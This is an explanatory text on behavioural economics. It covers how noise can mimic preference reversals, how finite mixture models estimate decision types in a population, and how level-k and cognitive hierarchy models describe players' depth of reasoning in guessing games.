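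Suppose 60 people in 100 slightly prefer the toss and 40 strongly prefer the $14. If everyone accurately reports what the toss is worth to them, 40 percent give a value below $14. When they choose between the two, the 40 still take the $14, but the other 60 are nearly indifferent and take it 45 percent of the time. As a result, 67 percent choose the $14, although 60 percent still prefer the toss.

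O'Donoghue and colleagues worked out which combinations of results noise could produce in this way, and compared them with 323 earlier experiments and 424 built from two recent papers. In 70 to 80 percent of these, more people favored the safer option when choosing than when valuing, yet 80 to 90 percent of the experiments were compatible with stable preferences. The recent papers also had choices and valuations from the same individuals, which allowed a much sharper test. It rejected stable preferences in about 80 percent of 84 groups of data, although it assumes that noise and preferences follow bell curves, and a rejection could also mean that this assumption is wrong. The old pattern also disappeared, with choosing making people look more cautious in about half of the groups and less cautious in the rest.

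So random noise explains the totals well but not the individuals. Some of what it leaves unexplained may come from the difficulty of the task. O'Donoghue and colleagues cite two other 2026 papers, by Bouchouicha and colleagues and by Shubatt and Yang, in which people have stable preferences but perceive values imprecisely. In both, different ways of asking push people's answers in different directions.

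Cognitive ability gives another clue, since a bias that comes from difficulty should be weaker in people who find the problem easier. Most of Stango and Zinman's biases are weaker in people with higher cognitive skills, but loss aversion isn't. This clue can mislead, though, because a rational answer may not come from careful thought. The survey counts people who accepted both coin-toss offers as rational, yet they had lower cognitive skills than those who turned one down. Some of them may have accepted because they hadn't thought about the $50.

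An experiment that changes the difficulty of the choice but not the payoffs would be more convincing. Someone who plays the toss six times gains $90 on average and loses money overall about one time in three. Few people can work this out in their heads, so a researcher could give half of the participants these figures and see how many more accept. The figures might also reduce people's fear of losing, so the researcher would need another group that faces no risk. That group could see a list of all the possible results of the six tosses and state what they would pay to receive the average for certain. Anyone who offers much less than $90 is having trouble with the arithmetic, which probably also explains part of their refusal to toss the coin.

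## Estimating the decision types in a population

An economist who has separated lasting differences from noise can look for the decision types in a population. Fitting one rule to everyone's average behaviour can be badly misleading, because the average may follow a rule that nobody uses.

### Averages that describe nobody

The textbook chapter *Combining Information from Multiple Participants* simulates 100 people learning a task over 120 trials. Each person guesses at first, then has a sudden insight and improves by nearly the same amount on every trial after that. Some have the insight almost at once, while others need about 80 trials. The group's average improves smoothly from the first trial, but none of the 100 learners follows that curve.

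The psychologist William Estes showed in 1956 that averaging keeps the shape of the individual curves if each parameter either stands alone or multiplies something that is the same for everyone, such as the number of trials. If each person's curve has the form a + bx + cx², with personal values of a, b and c, the average has that form too. If each person's curve has the form a + b·e^(−cx), the average has a different form, because c varies between people and is in the exponent. Psychologists long described the effect of practice with a power function, until Heathcote and colleagues found in 2000 that exponential curves fitted individuals' data better. *Power laws of learning and forgetting* cites simulations in which averaging curves of many different shapes produced something close to a power function.

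Discount factors also fail Estes's test, because a person's weight on a benefit t periods away is β^t. That is why the group with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 seemed to have a present bias that neither member had.

Abrupt switches cause the same problem in choices about risk. Suppose ten people choose between a gamble and a sure payment. One takes the payment once it reaches €50, another at €60, and so on up to €140. The share who take it rises steadily from 10 to 100 percent, so an economist who fits a model with one agent will conclude that the agent wavers over the whole range and takes €90 half of the time. If everyone were offered €90 on Monday and again on Tuesday, the model would predict that half of those who took it on Monday would refuse it on Tuesday, when in fact they would all take it again.

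### Four ways to fit a group

| Approach | What the economist estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | One set of parameters for everyone | The result may describe nobody |
| Separate individuals | A set of parameters for each person | Needs many choices per person, and counts noise as difference |
| Continuous distribution | The average and spread of each parameter | Usually assumes that everyone follows the same kind of rule |
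| Decision types | A few rules, and the share of people who follow each | The economist has to decide how many types there are |

Fitting a model to each person separately takes a lot of data. In 1994, John Hey and Chris Orme fitted 11 theories to each of 80 people, using 200 choices per person, but few data sets have that many. Estimating a continuous distribution of parameters across the population takes less data, and it works for people who differ by degree, like Lena and Paul, whose loss weights are 1 and 2. Jonas needs a separate decision rule, because he refuses a gamble whatever the prize, and no loss weight produces that behaviour.

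Economists can also combine the last two approaches. *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare* (2023) describes a population in which some people maximise expected utility and others don't, and in which people of the same type still differ in how they feel about risk.

### How a finite mixture model works

A finite mixture model treats the data as coming from a few decision types in unknown proportions. Write xᵢ for all of person i's choices, πₖ for the share of people who belong to type k, and f(xᵢ, θₖ) for the probability that someone of type k, whose rule has parameters θₖ, makes those choices. With K types, the probability of everything the economist observed is

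L = the product over all people i of [π₁f(xᵢ, θ₁) + … + π_K f(xᵢ, θ_K)].

This is the likelihood, and the economist looks for the shares and parameters that make it as large as possible. The difficulty is circular. To estimate a type's parameters, the economist has to know who belongs to it, and to work out who belongs to it, the economist has to know its parameters. The usual solution is a loop called expectation-maximisation:

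1. Guess the shares and the parameters.
2. For each person, calculate the probability of belonging to each type, τᵢₖ = πₖf(xᵢ, θₖ) / [π₁f(xᵢ, θ₁) + … + π_K f(xᵢ, θ_K)].
3. Estimate each type's parameters again from everyone's choices, counting person i with weight τᵢₖ, and set each type's share to the average of its τs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the shares stop changing.

The textbook chapter tests the loop on 1,000 simulated reaction times, with 30 percent drawn from a fast group averaging 100 milliseconds and the rest from a slow group averaging 150. Without knowing which group each time came from, the loop estimated a fast share of 28 percent and averages of 100.0 and 150.3 milliseconds. The loop can stop at an answer that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall, so economists run it from several starting guesses.

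As an example of step 2, suppose people of type A pick the safe option 30 percent of the time and people of type B 70 percent, and that A's share is 0.2 and B's is 0.8. Someone picks the safe option 4 times in 10. There are 210 ways to order such choices, so the probability of this result is 210 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7⁶ = 0.200 for type A and 210 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3⁶ = 0.037 for type B. The probability that the person is type A is therefore

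0.2 × 0.200 / (0.2 × 0.200 + 0.8 × 0.037) = 0.58.

In step 3, the economist gives this person a weight of 0.58 when estimating type A and 0.42 when estimating type B.

| Safe choices out of 10 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being type A | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

If the economist puts everyone in their more likely type, 21 percent of the population is classified as type A. That is close to the true share, but nearly one in five people in that group is really type B. Asking each person more questions, rather than testing more people, would make the sorting more accurate. With 40 questions, someone who picks the safe option 16 times is type A with a probability above 0.99.

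### Types that experimenters have found

The best-known application is to risk. *Risk and Rationality* (Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper, 2010) fitted a mixture model to three experiments, two in Switzerland and one in China, in which people valued lotteries with real gains and losses. About 80 percent of people distorted probabilities, and about 20 percent valued lotteries at close to their average payment. The model assigned almost everyone clearly to one of the two types.

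A mixture model set to estimate two types will return two types whether or not they exist, so it is important to check how clearly the model assigns people to types. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024) uses this check: if the model has captured real types, most people's probabilities of belonging to a given type should be close to 0 or 1.

Harrison and Rutström (2009), in *Expected utility theory and prospect theory*, used a mixture model to settle a contest between two theories. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, says that people judge gains and losses separately, weigh losses more heavily and distort probabilities. A common formula for the distortion replaces a probability p with

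p^δ / [p^δ + (1 − p)^δ]^(1/δ),

where δ = 1 means no distortion.

At the University of Central Florida, 158 students each chose between the lotteries in 60 pairs. Three of each student's choices counted for real money. Some students saw only gains, some received $15 at the start and saw only losses, and some saw both gains and losses. The data contain 9,311 choices, excluding the few cases where students said they were indifferent.

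| | Prospect theory fitted to all choices | Prospect theory in the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Share of choices | 100% | 45% |
| Loss weight | 1.4 | 5.8 |
| δ | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| How much a 10 percent chance counts | 12% | 17% |

Expected utility accounted for the other 55 percent of choices. When prospect theory is fitted to everyone's choices, the estimated agent barely minds losses and barely distorts probabilities. In the mixture, both effects are strong in the choices that prospect theory describes, because its estimates no longer have to fit the choices that follow expected utility. The loss weight of 5.8 is imprecise, with a plausible range from 2.6 to 9.0, but that whole range is above the single-agent estimate. A standard test that assumes one theory explains every choice overwhelmingly favours prospect theory, and would have led Harrison and Rutström to reject expected utility even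 though it describes about half of the choices. They present the mixture as the decent funeral that Kirman had requested for the representative agent.

In field experiments in developing countries, Harrison, Humphrey and Verschoor found that people looked risk averse when they fitted either expected utility theory or prospect theory alone. When they fitted both together, the people who followed expected utility were risk averse and the people who followed prospect theory were risk seeking. A government that designed crop insurance for one representative, risk-averse agent would misjudge many of its customers.

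Bruhin and colleagues' 20 percent share for people who go by the average payment is compatible with Harrison and Rutström's 55 percent share for expected utility, because expected utility also covers cautious people. The tasks differed too. Bruhin and colleagues asked participants to value gambles, while Harrison and Rutström asked them to choose between gambles. Such shares depend on the task and can't simply be applied to a country's population.

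Finding types also does not show how much they matter for predictions. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) sorts Bruhin and colleagues' participants into three groups and fits prospect theory to each. On average, the theory achieves 91 percent of the possible improvement over predicting the average payment, almost the same as with one agent for everybody. But the possible improvement varies a lot between the groups. Prospect theory reduces the prediction error only from 40 to 31 in one group, and from 150 to 44 in another. An economist who uses a single agent will not see that the theory improves predictions little for one group.

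In *Who is More Bayesian*, Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed experiments in which people saw balls drawn from one of two bingo cages and had to work out which cage it was. Bayes' rule, the correct way to combine the sample with the prior odds, was the best single description of their choices, but a significant share of people gave too much weight to the sample or to the prior odds. Still, participants' chances of being right were more than 96 percent of the best achievable, so a modeller who cares only about how often people are right could ignore the differences between types.

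### Too many types

Adding a type never makes the best fit worse, because the model can always give the new type a share of zero. Economists therefore penalise extra parameters, often with the Bayesian information criterion:

(number of parameters) × ln(number of people) − 2 × ln L.

Researchers choose the model with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC). In the example with types A and B, a third type adds two parameters, its share and how often it picks the safe option. With 200 people, that adds 2 × ln 200 = 10.6 to the BIC, so the log-likelihood, ln L, has to rise by more than 5.3 to justify the third type. *Combining Information from Multiple Participants* cites a comparison in which the BIC was the best criterion for choosing the number of types, although mixture models break one of the assumptions behind it.

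The criterion can still mislead if people differ by degree. Suppose most loss weights are near 1.5 and a few trail off towards 6. One bell curve fits this badly, so fitting a mixture model will produce an ordinary type and an extreme one, and with more data perhaps a third in between. Some signs suggest that a type isn't real, such as a tiny share, parameters that nearly match another type's, or many people with middling probabilities of belonging to it. The estimated shares may also change with the starting guess, because many combinations of shares and parameters fit about equally well. Harrison and Rutström warn that this problem gets worse as economists mix more theories. A more direct check is to fit the model to half of each person's choices and predict the other half, since a type that only describes accidents in the first half won't improve predictions of the second.

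### Types that are only noise

Eva and Tom have the same preferences, but Eva concentrates while Tom watches television. When both prefer the safe option, Eva takes it 90 percent of the time and Tom 60 percent. An experiment with only such choices would make Tom look like a bolder type. When both prefer the gamble, Eva takes the safe option 10 percent of the time and Tom 40 percent, so Tom looks more timid. An economist who includes both kinds of choice can see that Tom's rate is closer to half in both cases, which is a sign of noise.

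Estimates of how common a type is can depend heavily on how the economist treats noise. In an experiment in Qiao's *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026), a computer secretly picks one of two carts and then urn X or urn Y in that cart. Participants see the colour of a ball from the urn and estimate the probability that it came from urn X. Suppose the ball is purple, and purple balls make up 90 percent of urn X and 50 percent of urn Y in the first cart, and 20 and 40 percent in the second. Someone who considers both carts, as Bayes' rule requires, says 55 percent. A "best-fit" participant considers only the first cart, where purple is more common overall, and says 64 percent.

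Qiao's mixture model classified more than 60 percent of participants as Bayesian and about 17 percent as best-fit, while the rest hardly changed their estimates. These shares are uncertain, because the best-fit share roughly doubled, to about a third, when the model allowed types to differ in how noisy their answers were. The experiment is still good evidence that the types exist, because they predicted behaviour that Qiao had not used to define them. When participants earned more if the urn was X, best-fit participants raised their estimates for X by 8.4 percentage points and Bayesian participants by 0.5.

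Noise can also make it impossible to tell who is more cautious. Economists commonly assume that a person is more likely to choose an option the more its expected utility exceeds the alternative's. Suppose the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference in expected utility, and a person chooses between a sure €100 and a coin toss for €50 or €160. Someone with a γ of 1 has a d of 0.11 and takes the sure payment 52.8 percent of the time. Someone with a γ of 3 is more cautious, but utilities at that γ are so small that d is almost zero, and that person takes the sure payment only 50.0 percent of the time.

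With the standard utility functions, giving each person a separate noise level doesn't stop a model from predicting that the more cautious of two people will sometimes take the riskier option more often. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) proves that this holds whatever noise levels the economist assigns to them. An economist who uses such a model to sort people into cautious and bold types should therefore check the sorting against people's actual choices.

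*Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* (2024) fits five models of noisy choice to each of 253 people. Which model fits the most people best depends on whether their noise levels are allowed to differ. Three participants picked the same option every time, even when it paid less. The models could fit these three perfectly by treating them as extremely risk-loving people who always choose the opposite of what they want, but it seems more likely that they were not reading the questions.

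### Several people or one person with several rules

In a model of types, a share of 20 percent means that 20 percent of people always follow a rule. In what *Mixture models* calls a toolbox model, it means that everyone follows the rule in 20 percent of their decisions. Both models predict the same totals across the population. In the example with types A and B, 62 percent of all choices are safe whether the population is split or everyone switches between the two rules at random.

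If the population is split, about 14 percent of people pick the safe option at most three times in ten, compared with only about 4 percent if everyone switches. An economist who has each person's choices can therefore distinguish a split population from one in which everyone switches, provided the likelihood groups each person's choices together, as the formula for L above does. Harrison and Rutström's formula instead applies the mixture to each choice separately, because they wanted to let the same student follow expected utility in some choices and prospect theory in others. Their 55 percent is therefore a share of choices rather than of students.

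People may also switch utility functions when the context changes. *Context-Dependent Heterogeneous Preferences* (2023) considers a population in which some people always use one utility function, some always use another, and the rest use one in the first context and the other in the second. It shows that an economist can recover the share of each group from choices in the two contexts.

*A Random Rule Model* (Seror, 2026) describes choices between two lotteries without utility functions. Twelve simple rules each recommend the left lottery, recommend the right one or abstain. One picks the lottery whose most likely outcome is better, and another avoids the largest possible regret. The probability that people choose left is the combined weight of the rules that recommend left, divided by the combined weight of all the rules that don't abstain. The weights depend on features of the choice,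 such as how complex it is.

Seror proves that the economist can recover the weights if the rules change their recommendations often enough between similar choices. Suppose that in one choice only the salience rule, which looks at the most striking difference in payoffs, recommends left, only the regret rule recommends right, and 60 percent of people choose left. Salience then has 1.5 times the weight of regret. If the most-likely-outcome rule also recommends left in a similar choice and 75 percent choose left, it and salience together have three times the weight of regret, so the most-likely-outcome rule also has 1.5 times the weight of regret.

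On a data set with thousands of pairs of lotteries, the model closed 97 percent of the gap in accuracy between a neural network based on expected utility and the best available predictor. It also predicted a separate data set well, where the best predictor did much worse. However, about half the weight went to two rules that pick the left or the right lottery without comparing them. Seror interprets this as inattention among online participants, but people choosing at random would look the same. The data also record only the share of people choosing each lottery, so they can't show whether different people use different rules.

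*How Many Mechanisms?* (Seror 2026) measures how far a few simple rules could account for each person's choices, using an index that is close to 1 if a single rule could explain nearly all of them. Among 686 people who each made between 400 and 560 choices, the average was 0.545, but the two inattention rules alone would produce about 0.52, so the result gives very little support to the idea that each person has one rule. The small excess over 0.52 seems to be real, since a majority of these people had more concentrated choices than a fitted prospect theory could produce. In a sample of 279 people, the excess was much smaller. A modeller who divides a population into salience types and regret types is therefore probably dividing it wrongly, because most people seem to use several rules.

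### Deliberating some of the time

The same ambiguity affects models of thinking style. Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, suppose that a decision maker deliberates with probability α and picks the best option, and otherwise goes by intuition, which picks each option in proportion to its appeal, a. The probability of choosing x from a menu is

(1 − α) × a(x) / (total appeal of the menu) + α × (1 if x is the best option, otherwise 0).

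An economist can provably recover the share of choices made by deliberation (α), deliberation's ranking of the options and their intuitive appeal from choices out of menus of two and three. Suppose deliberation ranks X above Y and Y above Z. When all three are available, only intuition ever picks Y or Z, so if people pick them in the ratio 3 to 2, intuition must choose Y over Z 60 percent of the time. When X is removed, deliberation always picks Y. If people then choose Y 76 percent of the time, 0.6 × (1 − α) + α = 0.76, and α is 0.4.

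An α of 0.4 could mean that everyone deliberates in 40 percent of choices, or that 40 percent of people always deliberate. If people differ only in α, both interpretations give the same totals. The choice probability is linear in α, so it passes Estes's test, and one agent with the average α will match the group exactly on every menu. This is a rare case in which a single agent can represent people who differ in how much they deliberate. The match fails if people's intuitions also differ, because the appeals enter the probability as a ratio.

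### Recovering types from totals

Economists often have no records of individual choices, only totals such as the market shares of different products. Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Behavioral Types*, prove when totals can reveal the share of each type. The economist lists the options each type could ever choose, then tries to match every type with a different option from its list. If no such matching exists, no amount of data on the totals will reveal the shares. If exactly one exists, the totals always determine the shares, and if several exist, the totals determine them except in rare coincidences. To calculate the shares, the economist also needs to know how often each type picks each option.

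Suppose a bank offers a savings account, a bond fund and a share fund to three types of customer.

| Type | Savings account | Bond fund | Share fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never looks at the funds | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Avoids shares | 40% | 60% | 0 |
| Considers everything | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| All customers | 52% | 36% | 12% |

Twelve percent of customers buy the share fund. Only customers who consider every option buy it, and 60 percent of them do, so they make up 12/0.6 = 20 percent of all customers. They also account for 6 of the 36 percentage points of customers who buy the bond fund. The other 30 points must come from customers who avoid shares. Since 60 percent of that group buys the bond fund, it makes up 30/0.6 = 50 percent of all customers. The remaining 30 percent never look at the funds.

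If people like Jonas, who look at the funds but always choose the savings account because they dread a loss, replace the people who avoid shares, two types can choose only the savings account. We then can't match each type to a different option, and any split between people who never look and people like Jonas gives the same totals. To tell them apart, the bank would need to observe a situation in which they behave differently, for example after it makes the bond fund the default. People who never look would then end up in the fund, while people like Jonas would leave it. Kops and colleagues show more generally that observing choices on several occasions makes it easier to recover the types, and can also reveal how each type chooses.

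### Uncertainty about one agent or a spread across many

Even a correctly estimated distribution of parameters can describe either an economist's uncertainty about a single representative agent or differences between people. Suppose a coin toss wins 15 or loses 10, so that a person accepts it if their loss weight is below 1.5, and the estimated distribution makes every loss weight between 1 and 2 equally likely. If the distribution describes uncertainty about a single agent, then either all of 1,000 people will accept or none will, with equal probability. If it describes differences between people, about 500 will accept. The average forecast is 500 in both cases, but 480 acceptances would be ordinary for a varied population and impossible for a single representative agent.

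Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, scores theories separately under each interpretation. The first score measures how close the predictions come to the best possible ones, and the second measures how well the predicted spread of answers matches the real spread. She took the parameter distributions from a meta-analysis of earlier studies and tested them on Bruhin and colleagues' data without refitting them. As descriptions of one agent, the distributions for prospect theory achieved 66 percent of the accuracy that the theory achieves when fitted to the data, and those for expected utility achieved 85 percent. The distributions for disappointment aversion, a theory in which people give extra weight to results that fall short of what they expected, achieved 3 percent.

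When used to describe a population, expected utility and disappointment aversion could not produce as much variety as the participants showed. An estimated distribution can therefore describe one typical agent fairly well and still be wrong about how people differ. If an economist used the distribution for expected utility in a model with many agents, those agents would be too similar.

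## Modelling players who reason to different depths

Whether Jonas should accept the friend's offer doesn't depend on what anyone else does. An investor who hopes to sell just before a crash has a harder problem, because the crash comes when other investors sell, and they are trying to sell early too. Economists call such situations games, and people's choices in them depend partly on how far they reason about other people's reasoning.

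### What standard game theory assumes

In the guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. The average can't exceed 100, so two thirds of it can't exceed 67, and a rational player has no reason to go higher. A player who knows that the others are rational expects them to stay at or below 67, and picks at most 44. A player who also knows that the others know this picks at most 30. Each further round of this reasoning lowers the limit by a third. The limit falls below 1 after 12 rounds, and only 0 is left if the rounds continue forever.

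In game theory, common knowledge of rationality means that everyone is rational, everyone knows that everyone is rational, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2022) quote a participant who complained that "my head is hurting from this back-and-forth thinking ad infinitum".

If everyone picks 0, nobody can do better by changing only their own number, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and it is the only one in the game. A model with one representative agent reaches the same result without the chain of reasoning. If all players are identical and forecast correctly, they all pick the same number x, which must equal two thirds of x, so x is 0.

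Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) point out in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* that equilibrium combines two assumptions: players choose the best option given their beliefs, and their beliefs about the others are correct. The second can fail while the first holds. When players pick a number from 0 to 100 and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins, the average in experiments is typically between 20 and 35. A player who picks 0 therefore usually loses, while one who expects an average of 30 and picks 20 does well. Someone who picks a positive number may be perfectly rational and have a realistic view of the other players.

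### Two models of limited depth

In the level-k model, level-0 players choose at random, so in the guessing game their average is 50. Level-1 players assume that everyone else is at level 0 and choose the best reply, level-2 players assume that everyone else is at level 1, and so on. If the group is large enough for a player to ignore their own effect on the average, a player at level k picks

50 × (2/3)^k,

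which is 33 at level 1 and 22 at level 2.

It is odd that a level-2 player should believe that nobody is at level 0. In the cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer and colleagues, players at level k know that the others reason to different depths, but think that all of them reason less deeply than they do. The share of players at level k follows a Poisson distribution,

f(k) = e^(−τ) × τ^k / k!,

where τ is the average number of steps in the population. Each level is τ/k times as common as the one below it, so high levels are rare, which fits the idea that every extra step puts more strain on memory. A level-k player believes that the share of others at a lower level h is

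g(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k−1)].

If τ is 1.5, 22 percent of players are at level 0 and 33 percent at level 1. A level-2 player considers only these two groups, so they think that 22/(22 + 33), or 40 percent, of the others are at level 0 and 60 percent at level 1. They expect an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and pick 27.

| Level | Share of players if τ = 1.5 | Guess in the level-k model | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy model |
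|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33 | 33 |
| 2 | 25% | 22 | 27 |
| 3 | 13% | 15 | 24 |
| 4 | 5% | 10 | 23 |

In the cognitive hierarchy model the average guess is 33.5, so the winning number is about 22. Players who reason further have more accurate beliefs, and their guesses approach 22 instead of 0. In the level-k model the same mix of players has an average of about 30 and a winning number of 20. Level-2 players come closest, and players who reason further guess too low. Camerer and colleagues prefer their cognitive hierarchy model partly for this reason, though they report that the level-k model fits the data about as well.

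Both models also make predictions where equilibrium theory can't choose between several equilibria. Suppose each member of a group can work alone for a guaranteed 0.4, or join a project that pays each of them 1 if everybody joins and nothing otherwise. Everyone joining and everyone working alone are both equilibria. A level-1 player in a pair thinks that the other tosses a coin, so joining is worth 0.5 and the player joins. In a group of three, the chance that both others join is only 0.25, so the player works alone. Players at higher levels make the same choices. With τ at 1.5, 89 percent of people in pairs should join and 89 percent of people in threes should work alone. Experimenters have found that larger groups are more likely to end up with the worse outcome.

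### What people guess

*Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) describes the classic experiment. Nagel ran ten sessions with 15 to 18 people each and offered the winner of each round 20 German marks, about $13. The target was two thirds of the average in some sessions and a half or four thirds in others. Each group played four rounds and saw all the numbers after each one.

In the first round, the average guess was 37 when the target was two thirds and 27 when it was a half. Nobody in these sessions picked 0. Nearly half of the guesses were close to the level-1 or level-2 number, and only 6 to 10 percent were at level 3 or beyond. Guesses also clustered near the predicted levels when the target was four thirds. That is good evidence that people start from 50 and work outwards, because with that target a person who reasoned only by eliminating bad numbers would have none to eliminate.

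When the target was two thirds, the best first guess would have been about 25, and about a quarter of the players were near it. The median first guess was between 28 and 35, depending on the session, and by the fourth round it had fallen to between 3 and 10. Nagel found no sign that players had learned to reason more deeply. When steps are counted from the previous round's average instead of from 50, two steps remained the most common depth in every round. Most people corrected their last mistake, going relatively lower if they had been too high and higher if they had been too low. A group can therefore approach the equilibrium even if nobody in it works out the equilibrium by reasoning.

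Camerer and colleagues fitted τ to 24 sets of guessing-game data. The mean was 1.61 and the median 1.30, but groups differed a lot:

| Players | Average guess | Estimated τ |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 37.9 | 1.0 |
| 80-year-olds | 37.0 | 1.1 |
| American high-school students | 32.5 | 1.6 |
| Portfolio managers | 24.3 | 2.8 |
| Newspaper readers who entered a contest | 23.0 | 3.0 |
| Game theorists | 19.1 | 3.7 |

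Some of these groups are small (only 20 chief executives), and the newspaper readers chose to take part. In 60 other games, the median τ was 1.55 and the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.98 to 2.21. The model fitted the data better than equilibrium did in all five sets. It did badly in three games where many people chose the equilibrium option although no number of steps of reasoning leads to it.

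A low τ can mean that people expect little of others or that they cannot reason further themselves. The two-player guessing game helps to separate these explanations. Two thirds of the average of two numbers is always closer to the lower one, so picking 0 never loses, and doubts about the other player don't justify a higher number. Among 24 students at a community college in Pasadena, the average guess in this game was 54, about what random guessing would produce. At the nearby California Institute of Technology, the average was 22 and the most common guess was 0. So at least some of the shortfall in reasoning comes from players' own limits.

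### Fingerprints in sixteen games

A single guess is weak evidence of how a person reasons. Someone who picks 33 may be at level 1, or may just like the number. Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, therefore gave 88 students 16 different games without feedback between games. In each game, a player earned more the closer their guess was to their own target multiplied by their partner's guess, and the two players had different targets and limits on their guesses.

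Suppose you must guess between 100 and 500, aiming for 0.7 times your partner's guess, and your partner must guess between 300 and 900, aiming for 1.3 times yours. At level 1 you expect your partner to average 600, so you guess 0.7 × 600 = 420. At level 2 you expect your partner to guess 1.3 times the middle of your range, or 1.3 × 300 = 390, so you guess 0.7 × 390 = 273. At level 3 you guess 382, and in equilibrium you guess 210. Over 16 games, each level produces a distinctive series of guesses.

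Of the 88 students, 43 matched one of these series exactly in at least 7 of the games. Twenty were at level 1, 12 at level 2 and 3 at level 3, and 8 played the equilibrium. With hundreds of possible guesses in each game, chance can't plausibly explain this. The exact matches also show that the 35 students at levels 1 to 3 understood the game and calculated correctly. They differed from the textbook player only in having a simple view of what their partner would do.

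Costa-Gomes and Crawford also hid the targets and limits on the screen, so students had to look them up, and recorded what they looked at. A level-1 player needs only their own target and the partner's limits, while a level-2 player also needs their own limits and the partner's target. Using both guesses and searches, and a test for types that are only accidents of the data, the researchers could reliably classify 55 students: 29 at level 1, 14 at level 2, 1 at level 3, 10 who played the equilibrium and 1 who correctly anticipated the others. No simple rule described the other 33 students well, and they made up more than a third of the total.

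### Ability and learning

People who reason better might start at a higher level, learn faster, or both. Gill and Prowse (2016), in *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, tested the abstract reasoning of 780 students with 60 visual puzzles and split each session into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half. Groups of three then played ten rounds of the guessing game with a target of 0.7 and a prize of $6 a round. Each player knew which half the other two came from.

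In the first round, the two halves guessed almost the same, 42.9 and 43.6 on average, but differences appeared later. In the last two rounds, all three players picked 0 in 29 percent of cases in groups of high scorers, 15 percent in mixed groups and 13 percent in groups of low scorers. In mixed groups, high scorers earned $3.56 more than low scorers over the ten rounds, when the average player earned $20. A model that ignores ability would not explain these later differences, but one that gives abler people a higher level from the start would wrongly predict a clear difference in the first round.

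To explain the learning, Gill and Prowse fitted a level-k model in which level-0 players copy the previous round's average. High scorers reasoned at higher levels, especially against other high scorers. Low scorers did not adjust to their opponents.

Among the 270 students who filled in personality questionnaires, those who were more agreeable and emotionally stable also guessed closer to equilibrium and earned more, though the effect of ability was about 75 percent larger. Agreeable people may be better at imagining what others are thinking, and calm people may cope better with complicated tasks, but the experiment didn't test either explanation.

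### Does a person's level carry over?

Economists would like to measure a person's level in a laboratory game and use it to predict how that person will bid in an auction or trade shares. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, tested whether a level carries over even from one laboratory game to another. They had 116 students play four "undercutting" games and six guessing games like those of Costa-Gomes and Crawford. In one undercutting game, two players each pick a number from 1 to 7, and a player who picks exactly one below the other wins $10 from them. Picking 4 also beats any higher number. A level-1 player picks 4, a level-2 player 3 and a level-3 player 2, while in equilibrium both players pick 1.

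| Pair of games compared | Students at the same level in both | Expected if levels were random |
|---|---|---|
| Two undercutting games | 57.6% | 26.3% |
| Two guessing games | 34.7% | 31.1% |
| Undercutting games and guessing games | 27.3% | 29.4% |

A student's level in the undercutting games did not predict their level in the guessing games. If one student had a higher level than another in the undercutting games, that order was slightly more likely to reverse than to hold in the guessing games. The students also took five quizzes, including an intelligence test and the Cognitive Reflection Test. Quiz scores generally did not predict levels, but scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test did predict how much students' choices would earn on average.

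These results are a serious problem for the idea that level is a trait, but measurement problems may explain part of them. Students in the guessing games chose a predicted number exactly only 14 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent in Costa-Gomes and Crawford's experiment, which had longer instructions and a test of understanding. When guesses don't match exactly, economists have to assign each person to the nearest level, allowing for noise. The usual method tends to classify people as level 1 even if they guess at random, because level-1 players have vague beliefs and lose little by being slightly off. Half of the students were classified as level 1, and some of them may not have been reasoning in steps at all.

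That explanation is incomplete. Georganas and colleagues also analysed Costa-Gomes and Crawford's cleaner data and found that people were at the same level in two games only 42 percent of the time. When Georganas and colleagues changed the payoffs of a guessing game so that some guesses were best whatever the opponent did, very few students chose those guesses. The researchers suggest that people have many rules of thumb, and that working through levels is one that only some games trigger.

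Some evidence suggests that a player's level is somewhat stable across similar games. In an experiment by Chong and colleagues with 22 such games, players' levels in the first half explained 37 percent of the variation in their levels in the second half.

### Incentives and opponents

Defenders of these models reply that a person's level was never supposed to be fixed. It depends on how far they can reason, how much they gain by doing so, and how far they think their opponents will go. A chess master playing a child, for example, should not look ten moves ahead for traps the child will never set.

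Several experiments suggest that how far people reason depends on the stakes and on their opponents. When the stakes in a guessing game rose from $1 to $4 per player, Camerer and colleagues' estimate of τ, the average number of steps players reason, roughly doubled. In Gill and Prowse's experiment, high scorers on a cognitive test reasoned further against each other than against low scorers. Gill and Prowse also cite an experiment by Agranov and colleagues in which undergraduates made higher-level guesses when their opponents were graduate students who knew the game.

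But if a level can change with every game and every opponent, knowing it in one case predicts nothing about the next. Georganas and colleagues show this formally with a model in which each person has a capacity for each game and a level that can't exceed it. The model makes no predictions across games unless the economist restricts how levels vary. One possible restriction is that if one person reasons less deeply in game A than in game B, nobody reasons more deeply in A. The reply works only if the changes are predictable. Changes in a group's average level partly are, since higher stakes and stronger opponents tend to raise it. The evidence is worse for individuals, because some of Georganas and colleagues' students adjusted when they faced the student with the best quiz score, but neither levels nor quiz scores predicted which students would.

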